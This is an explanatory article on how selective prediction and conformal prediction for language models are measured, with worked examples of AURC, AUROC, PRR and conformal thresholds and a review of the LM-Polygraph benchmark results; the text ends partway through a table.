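# Benchmarks for selective prediction and conformal prediction with language models

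## How selective prediction and conformal prediction work and how they are scored

A language model will answer almost any question, and its wrong answers can read as fluently as its right ones. Selective prediction and conformal prediction are two ways of dealing with this. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is high enough, and it may pass the remaining inputs to a person. In conformal prediction, the system responds to every input with a set of candidate answers, and it makes the sets large enough to contain a correct answer with a probability the user chose beforehand, such as 90%. Both methods change only the output that reaches the user, not the model. A benchmark for them therefore has to measure whether the system's confidence is lower on wrong answers than on right ones, which an accuracy test does not measure.

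An uncertainty score is a number that should be higher when an output is more likely to be wrong, while a confidence score should be lower. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) collects such scores, most of which are computed in one of three ways. The first uses the probability that a language model assigns to each token, the small unit of text it writes in. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a score, and a low product indicates doubt. The second samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they disagree in meaning. The third asks the model how confident it is and uses the figure it states. Token probabilities require access to the model's internals, which many commercial services do not give, whereas sampling and asking need only the text.

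### The reject option

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when a classifier should decline to answer, assuming it knows the true probability of every label. The classifier gives the most likely label if its probability is above a single threshold, and otherwise rejects. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of d, then answering with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so answering is better than rejecting when p exceeds 1 − d. For example, if a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.8.

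Real systems do not know the true probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, treated the case in which the distribution of the data is unknown, and later work has kept their definitions. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The classifier f produces a label, and the selection function g takes the value 1 for inputs that the system answers and 0 for inputs that it rejects. Two quantities describe the pair:

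answer coverage = the average of g(x) over all inputs

selective risk = (the average of loss × g(x) over all inputs) ÷ answer coverage

With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among the answered inputs. A system can reach zero risk by rejecting everything, so neither risk nor coverage, the share of inputs answered, means much without the other. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the trade-off between them. They showed that in the idealised setting where some rule the learner could choose labels every input correctly, the best way to guarantee zero errors is to reject any input on which the rules that fit the training data disagree. This differs from thresholding a confidence score, which they call "the commonly used heuristic". Thresholding is therefore not guaranteed to be the best policy in general, and how well it works depends on the score.

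In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) brought the reject option to deep networks. Their method takes a trained network and a risk level set by the user, and rejects enough inputs to stay within that level with high probability. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to language models that reason at length. Their method stops a model partway through an answer when its estimated chance of finishing correctly drops below the value of abstaining. They tested two small open models from 2024. One of them, Phi-3, solved 16% of the problems in an olympiad mathematics set when it had to answer all of them. When it could abandon 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the simpler abstention rules.

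### Ten answers and their risk-coverage curve

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and we rank its answers from most to least confident. Marking each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0 gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. The following table shows what happens as we lower the confidence threshold past one answer at a time. Its last column shows what would happen if the confidence score had ranked all six right answers above all four wrong ones.

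| Answers given | Mark of the last one | Answer coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk | Selective risk, perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 40% | 1 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 60% | 1 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 70% | 2 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 1 | 80% | 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
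| 9 | 0 | 90% | 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 4 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against answer coverage. A user who can tolerate one error in five could let the system answer six of the ten questions, because at seven the risk jumps to 0.286. Risk can also fall as coverage grows. Here it falls between the fourth answer and the sixth because the fifth and sixth are both correct, so the one early mistake is a smaller share of the answers.

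Benchmarks usually want one number per method, and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) supplies it. Write R(k) for the selective risk when the system gives its k most confident answers out of n. Then

AURC = (1/n) × [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(n)]

which is the form that Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, use for language models. The ten risks in the table add up to 1.886, so the AURC is 0.189. Lower is better. A random ordering would have an expected risk of 0.4 at every step and hence an AURC of 0.4. The perfect ordering scores 0.113, not zero, since the system has to let the errors in eventually as coverage approaches 100%. Many papers multiply the figure by 100, and the example would then read 18.9.

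*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) introduced the measure and illustrated it with an image classifier on the 10,000 pictures of the CIFAR-100 test set. The classifier was wrong on about 29% of the pictures when it labelled them all and on about 6% when it labelled only the half it was most confident about. A perfect ordering, with every correct label ranked above every wrong one, would have reached zero risk at 71% coverage. Because the AURC of a perfect ordering depends on the classifier's accuracy, the paper proposes subtracting it from the measured AURC. The difference is the excess AURC, which is 0.189 − 0.113 = 0.076 for the ten answers. For large test sets, the paper approximates the AURC of a perfect ordering by r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the error rate at full coverage. The approximation is poor for only ten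 answers, giving 0.094 instead of 0.113.

AURC gives more weight to mistakes made with higher confidence. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) rewrites it as a weighted error rate. In the finite form above, a mistake at position i in the ordering adds (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n), because it counts in every average from that position onward. In the example, the mistake in fourth place contributes 0.110 of the total of 0.189, and the one in last place contributes 0.010. A mistake in first place would add 0.293, so a few confident mistakes can account for most of a model's AURC.

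AURC also depends on both how often the model is right and how well its confidence sorts the answers. A second model that is wrong on one question in ten and whose confidence is random has an expected AURC of 0.1, better than the first model's 0.189, although its confidence is worthless for deciding which answers to withhold. Even excess AURC separates the two models only narrowly (0.090 for the second and 0.076 for the first), because an accurate model can have only a small excess.

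The confidence scores do not need to be true probabilities. A score is calibrated if, among answers with confidence 0.6, about 60% are right. Eusebi and colleagues point out that a score can be perfectly calibrated yet useless for deciding which answers to withhold, or useful for that yet badly calibrated. A model that gave each of the ten answers a confidence of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated, since six of them are right, but its scores would not separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Cubing every positive confidence score would ruin the calibration but keep the answers in the same order, so the AURC would not change.

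### AUROC and the prediction rejection ratio

Two other measures look at the ordering more directly. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random correct answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher confidence) ÷ (all such pairs)

Six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Three right answers rank above the mistake in fourth place, five above the one in seventh, and all six above each of the last two, for a total of 3 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 20. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer ranks higher, 20/24 or 0.833. Random confidence gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. A pair with tied scores usually counts as half.

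AUROC requires each answer to be labeled right or wrong. The 2025 paper *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* describes a common practice for language models in which evaluators label each generated answer 0 or 1 and then test how well the uncertainty score predicts the label. Labeling is straightforward for multiple-choice questions, but translations and summaries vary in quality, so someone has to choose the level at which they count as correct. Vashurin and colleagues criticize researchers for choosing this threshold rather arbitrarily, which makes results inconsistent across papers.

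The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) avoids the cut-off by working with average quality. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a study of programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, sets out the calculation in steps. Sort the outputs by uncertainty. At each rejection rate, remove that share of the outputs, the most uncertain first, and take the mean quality of those that remain. The area under the resulting curve is the raw score. PRR then places it between the area for random rejection and the area for an oracle, an imaginary score that rejects outputs in exact order of quality from the worst up:

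PRR = (area for the score − area for random rejection) ÷ (area for the oracle − area for random rejection)

Each of the ten answers has a quality of 1 or 0, so mean quality is the accuracy of the remaining answers. Its average over the ten steps is 0.811 for the model's own ordering, 0.6 for random rejection and 0.887 for the oracle. PRR is therefore 0.211/0.287, or about 0.74, which means the model's ordering achieves roughly three quarters of the possible improvement over random rejection. The noisy but accurate model from above would get an expected PRR of 0. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), Malinin and Gales call negative values "perverse" because uncertainty is then higher for accurate predictions than for mistakes.

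Like AURC, PRR is sensitive to errors among the most confident answers. Swapping the first and fourth marks in the example makes the model's most confident answer wrong. AUROC then falls only from 0.833 to 0.708, but PRR falls from 0.74 to 0.10, and AURC rises from 0.189 to 0.372, which is nearly as bad as random.

The name PRR also covers more than one calculation. *ReDAct* (2026), a paper on agents that hand uncertain decisions to another model, computes PRR only up to a rejection rate of 50%, so that extreme rejection cannot inflate the quality figures. Averaged over the six steps from no rejection to half, the ten answers in the example score 0.60. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) notes that random rejection gives a steadily falling line in Malinin's original curves but a flat one in an accuracy-rejection curve.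 The line falls when the remaining errors are divided by all ten inputs instead of by those still answered, and the example then scores 0.67. If answers are marked right or wrong and no confidence scores are tied, this older version equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it adds no information to AUROC. The same ordering can therefore score 0.74, 0.67 or 0.60, which is a reason to check the definition before comparing PRR values from different papers. Researchers also disagree about which measure a benchmark should report. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), for instance, prefers PRR because many of the alternatives mix in the model's accuracy.

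### Split conformal prediction

A risk-coverage curve describes how a system did on one test set, but it does not by itself guarantee anything about the next question. Conformal prediction is designed to provide such a guarantee. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents it as a technique that assumes nothing about the model and very little about the data. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, sets aside some labelled examples that the model has not trained on. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the procedure in four steps, starting with whatever signal of uncertainty the model provides.

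For a multiple-choice question, that signal is usually the probability of each option. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gets these probabilities by taking the model's raw scores for the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and rescaling them to add up to 1.

The next step turns this into a nonconformity score, a number that grows as a candidate answer fits the question worse. The simplest choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the candidate. (The literature calls it LAC and often sets it beside a rival, APS, which adds up probabilities from the most likely option downward.)

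The next step is calibration, which uses n questions with known answers, called the calibration set. The user computes the nonconformity score of the correct answer to each question and chooses an acceptable error rate α. The threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

With 19 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, because (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 18. Suppose the 19 scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.39, 0.46, 0.54, 0.61, 0.68, 0.75, 0.82 and 0.94. The threshold is then 0.82.

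The last step is to form the prediction set for a new question by including every option whose score is at or below the threshold. Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 0.55, B 0.24, C 0.15 and D 0.06. The nonconformity scores are then 0.45, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.94. Only A and B are within the threshold, so the system returns {A, B}. If the model had put 0.97 on one option, the set would contain only that option, and if the four probabilities had been nearly equal, it would contain all four. The set can also be empty. If the calibration scores had been lower and the threshold had been 0.30, only options with a probability of at least 0.70 would be included, and none of the options in the example would qualify.

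Conformal prediction guarantees that the prediction set for a new question contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. If nothing distinguishes the new question from the 19 calibration questions, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked together. The set contains the correct answer whenever that score is among the lowest 18, which has a probability of 18/20, exactly 90%. The formula uses n + 1 because it counts the new question too. With ten calibration questions, taking the ninth smallest score as the 90th percentile would give a probability of only 9/11, about 82%. The formula gives the tenth smallest score, for a probability of 10/11, about 91%. With eight or fewer, no calibration score is high enough at α = 0.1, so the set must include every option to keep the guarantee.

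The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but a bad model produces larger sets. If the nonconformity scores were random noise, each option would be included with a probability of about 0.9, so the set for a four-option question would contain about 3.6 options on average and be nearly useless.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The counting argument assumes that nothing distinguishes the new question from the others. This condition is called exchangeability, and it means that shuffling the calibration and test examples together would not change their joint distribution. It is weaker than assuming that examples are independent draws from one distribution, but it fails easily in practice. Kumar and colleagues tested an early open model, LLaMA-13B, on 16 subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When they calibrated and tested on the same subject,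 the prediction sets contained the correct answer close to 90% of the time. That fell to about 83% when they calibrated on high-school computer science and tested on business ethics.

The 90% guarantee is an average over inputs, so it does not apply to each question separately, even when the data are exchangeable. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population split into two groups, one with 90% of the people and the other with 10%. Sets that always contain the right answer for the larger group and never for the smaller one still reach 90% overall. The same could happen with an exam that is 90% history and 10% law. A guarantee for every individual input would be far stronger, but no method can provide one in general without further assumptions. A user given the answer set {A, B} therefore knows only that the procedure succeeds on 90% of questions like those in the calibration set,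 and the success rate may be much lower for some kinds of question.

The average is also over calibration sets. A deployed system typically uses a single calibration set, and its long-run success rate with that set will be somewhat above or below 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of this rate for the standard case of independent examples. With 19 calibration questions, it is a Beta(18, 2) distribution, which has a mean of 0.9 but puts about an 8% probability on a success rate below 80%. With 1,000 calibration questions, the rate typically falls between 88% and 92%, so they recommend using about that many. A benchmark result of 89% therefore doesn't indicate a faulty method if the calibration set was small.

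Benchmarks score conformal methods on conformal coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain a correct answer, and set size, the average number of candidates in a set. Coverage is a target to meet, since a method can reach 100% by returning every option. Among methods that meet the target, smaller sets are more informative, though Angelopoulos and Bates caution that the smallest average is not necessarily best. Sets should be small for easy questions and large for hard ones, and the average may not show whether they are.

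Kumar and colleagues suggest using the size of a prediction set as a filter, for example by answering only when the set has one member. The 90% coverage guarantee applies to sets of all sizes together, so it does not extend to the filtered answers. Single-member sets could be wrong more than 10% of the time if larger sets were wrong less often, so coverage needs to be checked separately at each size. Kumar and colleagues found coverage close to 90% even for single-member sets in most subjects, but they ran this check on only one model, LLaMA-13B, and 16 subjects.

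"Coverage" has two meanings in this literature. Eusebi and colleagues use it for the share of inputs that the system answers, so 90% coverage means that the system withheld one answer in ten. This figure doesn't measure how many of the other answers were right. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, use "coverage rate" for the share of prediction sets that contain the true answer. If that rate is 90%, the system returned a set for every input, but one set in ten lacked the true answer. Eusebi and colleagues adapted their five question sets from those of Ye and colleagues, so the two papers report different kinds of coverage on related data.

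## LM-Polygraph, a benchmark for withholding doubtful answers and generated texts

LM-Polygraph is an open-source Python library that computes uncertainty scores for the output of language models, and it includes a benchmark for comparing those scores. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) introduced the library along with a chat program that displays a confidence score beside each answer. Its first experiments covered the seven-billion-parameter versions of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Vashurin and colleagues later used the library to build a larger benchmark, with more scores, different measures of answer quality and a separate test for the individual claims in a long text. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so their results are mainly of historical interest. The scoring methods have remained more useful, and researchers were still running the library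 in 2026.

### Why earlier results were hard to compare

The library implements nearly thirty uncertainty scores, but there was no agreed way to compare them when Vashurin and colleagues began their work. Some studies reported the rank correlation between uncertainty and answer quality, which does not measure how much the quality of the remaining answers improves when a system withholds doubtful ones. Others reported AUROC, which requires a cut-off between right and wrong answers, and each study chose its own. The benchmark uses PRR, which needs no cut-off.

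Many studies also judged answers with n-gram measures, which count the runs of words that an answer shares with a reference text. "The bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe" share nearly all their words, so an n-gram measure gives the wrong answer a high mark. An uncertainty score that correctly flagged that answer would then get a worse rating. The benchmark keeps one n-gram measure for comparison with older work but relies mostly on trained models that compare meanings.

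The last complaint is that several papers compared a new score with entropy measures but left out the plain probability of the answer, which is often harder to beat when answers are short. A new score could therefore look like an advance without improving on the simplest method.

### Tasks and quality measures

The selective prediction part of the benchmark covers question answering, translation and summarisation. The table gives the average length of the reference answers in tokens.

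| Dataset | Task | Reference length | Quality measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation about a text | 4 | AlignScore |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions with no supporting text | 4 | AlignScore |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 3 | Accuracy |
| GSM8k | School mathematics problems in words | 129 | Accuracy |
| WMT-14 | French to English translation | 33 | COMET and AlignScore |
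| WMT-19 | German to English translation | 34 | COMET and AlignScore |
| XSum | Summaries of news articles | 30 | ROUGE-L and AlignScore |

COMET is a trained model that rates translations, and ROUGE-L is the n-gram measure. AlignScore is a trained model that estimates how well one text supports another. For question answering, Vashurin and colleagues use the model's answer as the supporting text and the reference answer as the claim. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney", an exact-match test fails the answer, but AlignScore can pass it. This choice is lenient, since an answer that names the right city but adds a false detail could also pass.

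The benchmark uses at most 2,000 test items from each dataset, except MMLU, where the limit is 100 questions per subject. It also reserves 1,000 training examples per dataset for scores that need fitting. Prompts include five worked examples for TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8k, and none for translation or summarization. For CoQA, they include the earlier questions in the conversation.

The main experiments use the base versions of two open models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B, which have not been trained to follow instructions. These tests are white-box, meaning the scores can use token probabilities and internal activations. The black-box tests, in which the scores can use only the text, cover just CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU. They use the instruction-following versions of the same two models, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

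### How the scores work

The scores that take the least compute use only the token probabilities of a single answer. Suppose the tokens in a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of the whole sequence is their product, 0.36, and the uncertainty score is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so a 50-token answer also comes to 0.36 even if every token has a probability of 0.98. Perplexity corrects for length by using the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 1.41 for the short answer and 1.02 for the long one.

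Token entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model could have written instead. At each position,

entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all possible tokens)

If the model divides its probability equally among four tokens, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. If it puts 0.97 on one token and 0.01 on each of three others, the entropy is 0.17. Mean token entropy is the average of the entropies at each token position in the answer.

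These scores count probability split between two synonyms as doubt, just as they do probability split between two conflicting facts. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to separate the two cases with a second model, trained for natural language inference (NLI), which estimates whether one text entails or contradicts another. Suppose a model writes that a chemist was born in Vienna, and for the last word it gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.6, "Graz" 0.2 and "a" (as in "a small town") 0.2. CCP counts "Graz" because it contradicts the original claim, but leaves out "a" because it neither contradicts nor entails the claim. The word's score is therefore 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. CCP then multiplies these ratios over all the tokens in the claim and subtracts the product from 1.

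Other scores require several sampled answers to the same question. Suppose four of five samples mean Paris in different words, with sequence probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the fifth means Lyon, with a probability of 0.1. Averaging −ln p over the five gives a sequence entropy of 1.94, which is high because the model has many ways to say the same thing. Semantic entropy first groups answers that entail each other and adds up the probabilities in each group:

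semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of the group's share of samples × ln of its total probability)

For this example, it is −0.8 × ln 0.7 − 0.2 × ln 0.1 = 0.75. If the five samples had meant five different cities, it would have stayed at 1.94. A related score called SAR (shifting attention to relevance) gives more weight to samples that resemble the others, rather than sorting samples into distinct groups. It also gives more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning.

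Graph measures drop the probabilities and use only the similarity between samples. They start from a table with one row and one column per sample, in which each entry is the similarity of two answers. That can be the share of words they have in common or the NLI model's probability that one entails the other. The degree of an answer is the sum of its row, and the degree matrix holds these sums on its diagonal. With K samples,

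uncertainty = 1 − (sum of all degrees) ÷ K²

This is 1 minus the average similarity. If the four Paris answers have a similarity of 1 with each other and 0 with Lyon, the entries add up to 16 + 1 = 17, and the uncertainty is 1 − 17/25 = 0.32. Five answers with the same meaning would score 0, and five unrelated ones would score 0.8. Another graph measure adds up eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. The sum works as a continuous count of the separate meanings and equals 2 here. These measures need only the text, but the user has to generate several answers to every question.

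Density scores use the model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing a text. Researchers calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors over a set of training examples. They then score a new text with vector h by its squared Mahalanobis distance, (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ), which grows as the text becomes less like the training examples. The distance helps detect unfamiliar inputs, but a model can also be wrong about a familiar kind of question. The library therefore includes a hybrid, HUQ, that combines a density ranking with a ranking by token probabilities.

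Finally, a user can ask the model to assess its own answer. To compute the score P(True), the user shows the model its answer in a second prompt and asks whether it is true. The score is based on the probability of the token "True". For stated confidence (also called verbalised confidence), the model writes a number or a phrase such as "likely". It can do so with the answer or in a second turn, for one guess or several, and with or without reasoning first.

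### Which scores did best, and on what

Plain sequence probability was hard to beat on multiple-choice questions. For Stable LM, its PRR of 0.52 on MMLU was the highest of all the scores, and for Mistral it reached 0.47, just behind CCP at 0.48. The degree matrix with NLI similarity reached 0.35 and 0.41 on the two models, and semantic entropy 0.22 and 0.39. When the answer is a single letter, more samples add little to the probability that the model already gave that letter. (These figures, like all those for single datasets in this benchmark, cover rejection rates up to 50%.)

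Sampling helped more when the answers were short but free in form. On TriviaQA, the degree matrix reached 0.63 for Stable LM and 0.67 for Mistral, compared with 0.56 and 0.63 for sequence probability. On CoQA, it reached 0.37 and 0.35, compared with 0.28 and 0.33. But averaged over all four question-answering datasets, sequence probability scored 0.43 for Stable LM and 0.48 for Mistral, and no other score did better, even those that need several samples. The pure density scores averaged between 0 and 0.14. P(True) scored 0.03 and −0.03, no better than random, and Vashurin and colleagues suggest that the models were too small to recognise what they did not know.

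A newer study supports the result for sequence probability. Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, had language models write and revise scoring programs over hundreds of rounds, keeping the programs that worked best. They tested selective prediction with Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets, including CoQA, MMLU, GSM8k and several translation sets. Sequence probability had an average PRR of 0.544, compared with 0.546 for the best score. However, the comparison didn't include scores based on sampled answers, which were the main alternatives to sequence probability in the earlier benchmark.

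Sequence probability did worse on summaries. On XSum, with AlignScore measuring summary quality, its PRR was −0.09 for Stable LM and 0.06 for Mistral, while the degree matrix reached 0.30 for both. Mean token entropy scored −0.41 and −0.33, so using it to reject summaries was much worse than rejecting them at random. The summaries were very poor, with an average AlignScore of 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral. An uncertainty score could therefore do little except pick out the rare summaries that were not failures, and the ranking of uncertainty scores may not carry over to a model that summarises well.

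For translation, the best method depended on the quality measure. On WMT-19 with Stable LM, sequence probability had a higher PRR than the degree matrix when quality was measured with COMET (0.50 versus 0.41), but a lower one with AlignScore (0.11 versus 0.31).

Vashurin and colleagues also pooled the outputs of both base models and grouped them by length in characters. The table below gives the PRR of five scores in each group, with AlignScore as the quality measure.

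| Length in characters | Sequence probability | Mean token entropy | Semantic entropy | SAR | Degree matrix, NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
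| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Sequence probability's score falls from 0.71 for the shortest outputs to 0.26 for the longest. The degree matrix's score starts at 0.64 and ends at 0.63, ranging from 0.56 to 0.78 in between. Perplexity corrects for length but also falls from 0.71 to 0.26, so the shrinking product of token probabilities is not the whole explanation. A likelier cause is that a long text can express the same content in many ways, so its token probabilities reflect wording more than correctness.

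The table probably overstates how well the degree matrix works on long outputs. Its PRR exceeds 0.7 in four of the length groups, but was between 0.21 and 0.34 on each dataset with long outputs, measured with AlignScore (or accuracy for GSM8k). The two sets of figures may cover different rejection rates, but pooling the datasets could also explain much of the gap. A length group can mix translations, which had an average AlignScore above 0.8, with summaries, which had an average near zero. An uncertainty score that is merely higher for summaries than for translations then gets a high PRR, even if it can't identify the bad translations, as a system that only translates would need it to.

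In the black-box tests, stated confidence did well on MMLU and poorly on the other two datasets. The table below compares the best of six ways of asking for confidence with the best score based on sampled answers.

| Model | Kind of score | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Stated confidence | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Sampled answers | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
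| Mistral 7B | Stated confidence | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | Sampled answers | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Stable LM 2 12B | Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Stable LM 2 12B | Sampled answers | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

The advantage on MMLU is clear for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral, but Stable LM only ties. PRR also depended heavily on the prompt. For Mistral on MMLU, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.34 across the six prompts, and no prompt was best everywhere. The prompts also changed the answers. When Stable LM reasoned before answering, its accuracy on MMLU dropped from 51% to 43%, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 76% to 79%. Scores in different rows may therefore be based on different answers, and a prompt with a good PRR can still leave the user with more errors.

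### Finding false claims in biographies

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, and a single score for the whole text can't show which are false. The claim-level part of the benchmark tests whether scores for individual claims can. Vashurin and colleagues object to an earlier protocol in which people labelled claims written by one model and researchers then computed a different model's uncertainty on the same text. The second model might never have written that text, so its token probabilities there are weak evidence about its own mistakes. Letting each model write freely avoids this problem, but each new text contains new claims that someone has to check.

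In the procedure Vashurin and colleagues describe, GPT-4 first lists the most famous people since 1900, and the model under test writes a biography of up to 256 tokens for each of 100 people. GPT-4 then splits each biography into single claims and matches each claim to the tokens that express it. The matching fails for about 5% of claims. Finally, GPT-4 labels each claim as supported, unsupported or unknown after reasoning about it. The benchmark discards the unknown claims, which made up at most 8%. This yields between 1,031 and 3,104 claims for each combination of model and language (English, Arabic, Russian or Chinese).

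To check GPT-4's labels, three people annotated a random sample of claims in each language. GPT-4 agreed with them on 98% of 97 English claims and on 89% of the claims in each of the other languages. Vashurin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is reliable enough to serve as ground truth, but outside English it mislabelled about one claim in nine. In the human-checked Russian sample, only 15.6% of claims were false, whereas GPT-4 labelled 58.6% as unsupported in the full Russian run. The paper does not explain the difference. Either the sample was unrepresentative or something changed between the check and the full run, so the 89% may not apply to the full Russian results.

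Sampling-based scores do not fit this task, because a second biography of the same person may not mention the claim at all. That leaves scores that can use the tokens of one claim, and CCP did best, with an AUROC of 0.74 for Mistral in English, 0.73 in Arabic, 0.67 in Russian and 0.61 in Chinese. Sequence probability reached 0.65, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.51. In Chinese, P(True) tied with CCP. An AUROC of 0.74 means that a random false claim looks more doubtful than a random true one about three times in four, so a user who deleted claims by this score would lose many true ones. (Conformal methods can attach a guarantee to such deletions.)

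The differences between languages are hard to interpret because only one model, Jais, wrote biographies in more than one language. CCP did slightly better on Jais's Arabic claims (0.73) than on its English ones (0.68).

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested scores on nine datasets of short claims, most averaging 10 to 25 tokens. Their best evolved programs beat sequence probability, the strongest existing score in their comparison, on six of the nine. The search had used training data from only one of these datasets. The gains carried over to other kinds of claims but not to selective prediction, where many of the same programs did worse than sequence probability.

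### Turning scores into readable confidence

Users can rank answers by their degree-matrix scores, but they can infer little from a score of 0.32 about how good an answer is likely to be. The benchmark therefore also tests ways of converting raw scores into a confidence between 0 and 1. The simplest methods rescale the scores linearly or replace each score with its rank among the calibration examples. The resulting values fall between 0 and 1 but don't necessarily match the quality of the answers.

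Vashurin and colleagues propose two ways to convert uncertainty into confidence using measured quality. The first divides the calibration examples into bins by uncertainty and reports the average quality in the bin. This can change the order of answers, since a bin with higher uncertainty may happen to have better ones. The second, isotonic regression, fits a curve from uncertainty to quality that never rises. Suppose calibration answers with uncertainty 1, 2 and 3 had quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. Because quality rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the method merges the last two answers into one point with uncertainty 2.5 and quality 0.55. It then draws a straight line from the first point to the merged one, so a new answer with uncertainty 2 gets a confidence of 0.67.

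The benchmark compares the conversions by the mean squared difference between confidence and measured quality. Both bins and isotonic regression did better than simple rescaling for almost every score. Isotonic regression also preserved the ordering, so it changed PRR by at most 0.001 for all but one of the 23 scores, while bins changed it by as much as 0.78. The resulting confidence is an estimate of average quality on data like the calibration set, without the kind of guarantee that conformal prediction provides.

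### Ambiguous questions and questions with several answers

Most of the benchmark's questions have one correct answer, so a high uncertainty score usually means the model does not know it. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses the LM-Polygraph library to test what happens when uncertainty has other causes. Its test data consists of 539 sets of three related questions, built from an existing collection of questions with several answers. GPT-5 rewrote each original question, and people checked or corrected the results.

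One version in each set has a single correct answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", accepts any of several answers. The third leaves out a needed detail, for example by replacing the name of a region with "that region". A response to this ambiguous version counts as correct only if the model asks for clarification, points out the ambiguity or declines to answer. GPT-5 graded the responses and agreed with a human annotator at least 98% of the time on each type of question.

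The study covered 16 scores and five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The table shows the average PRR over the five models. Semantic density, a score not in the older benchmark, measures how much of the sampled answers' probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the model's main answer.

| Score | One answer | Several valid answers | One answer, plus ambiguous | All three types |
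|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
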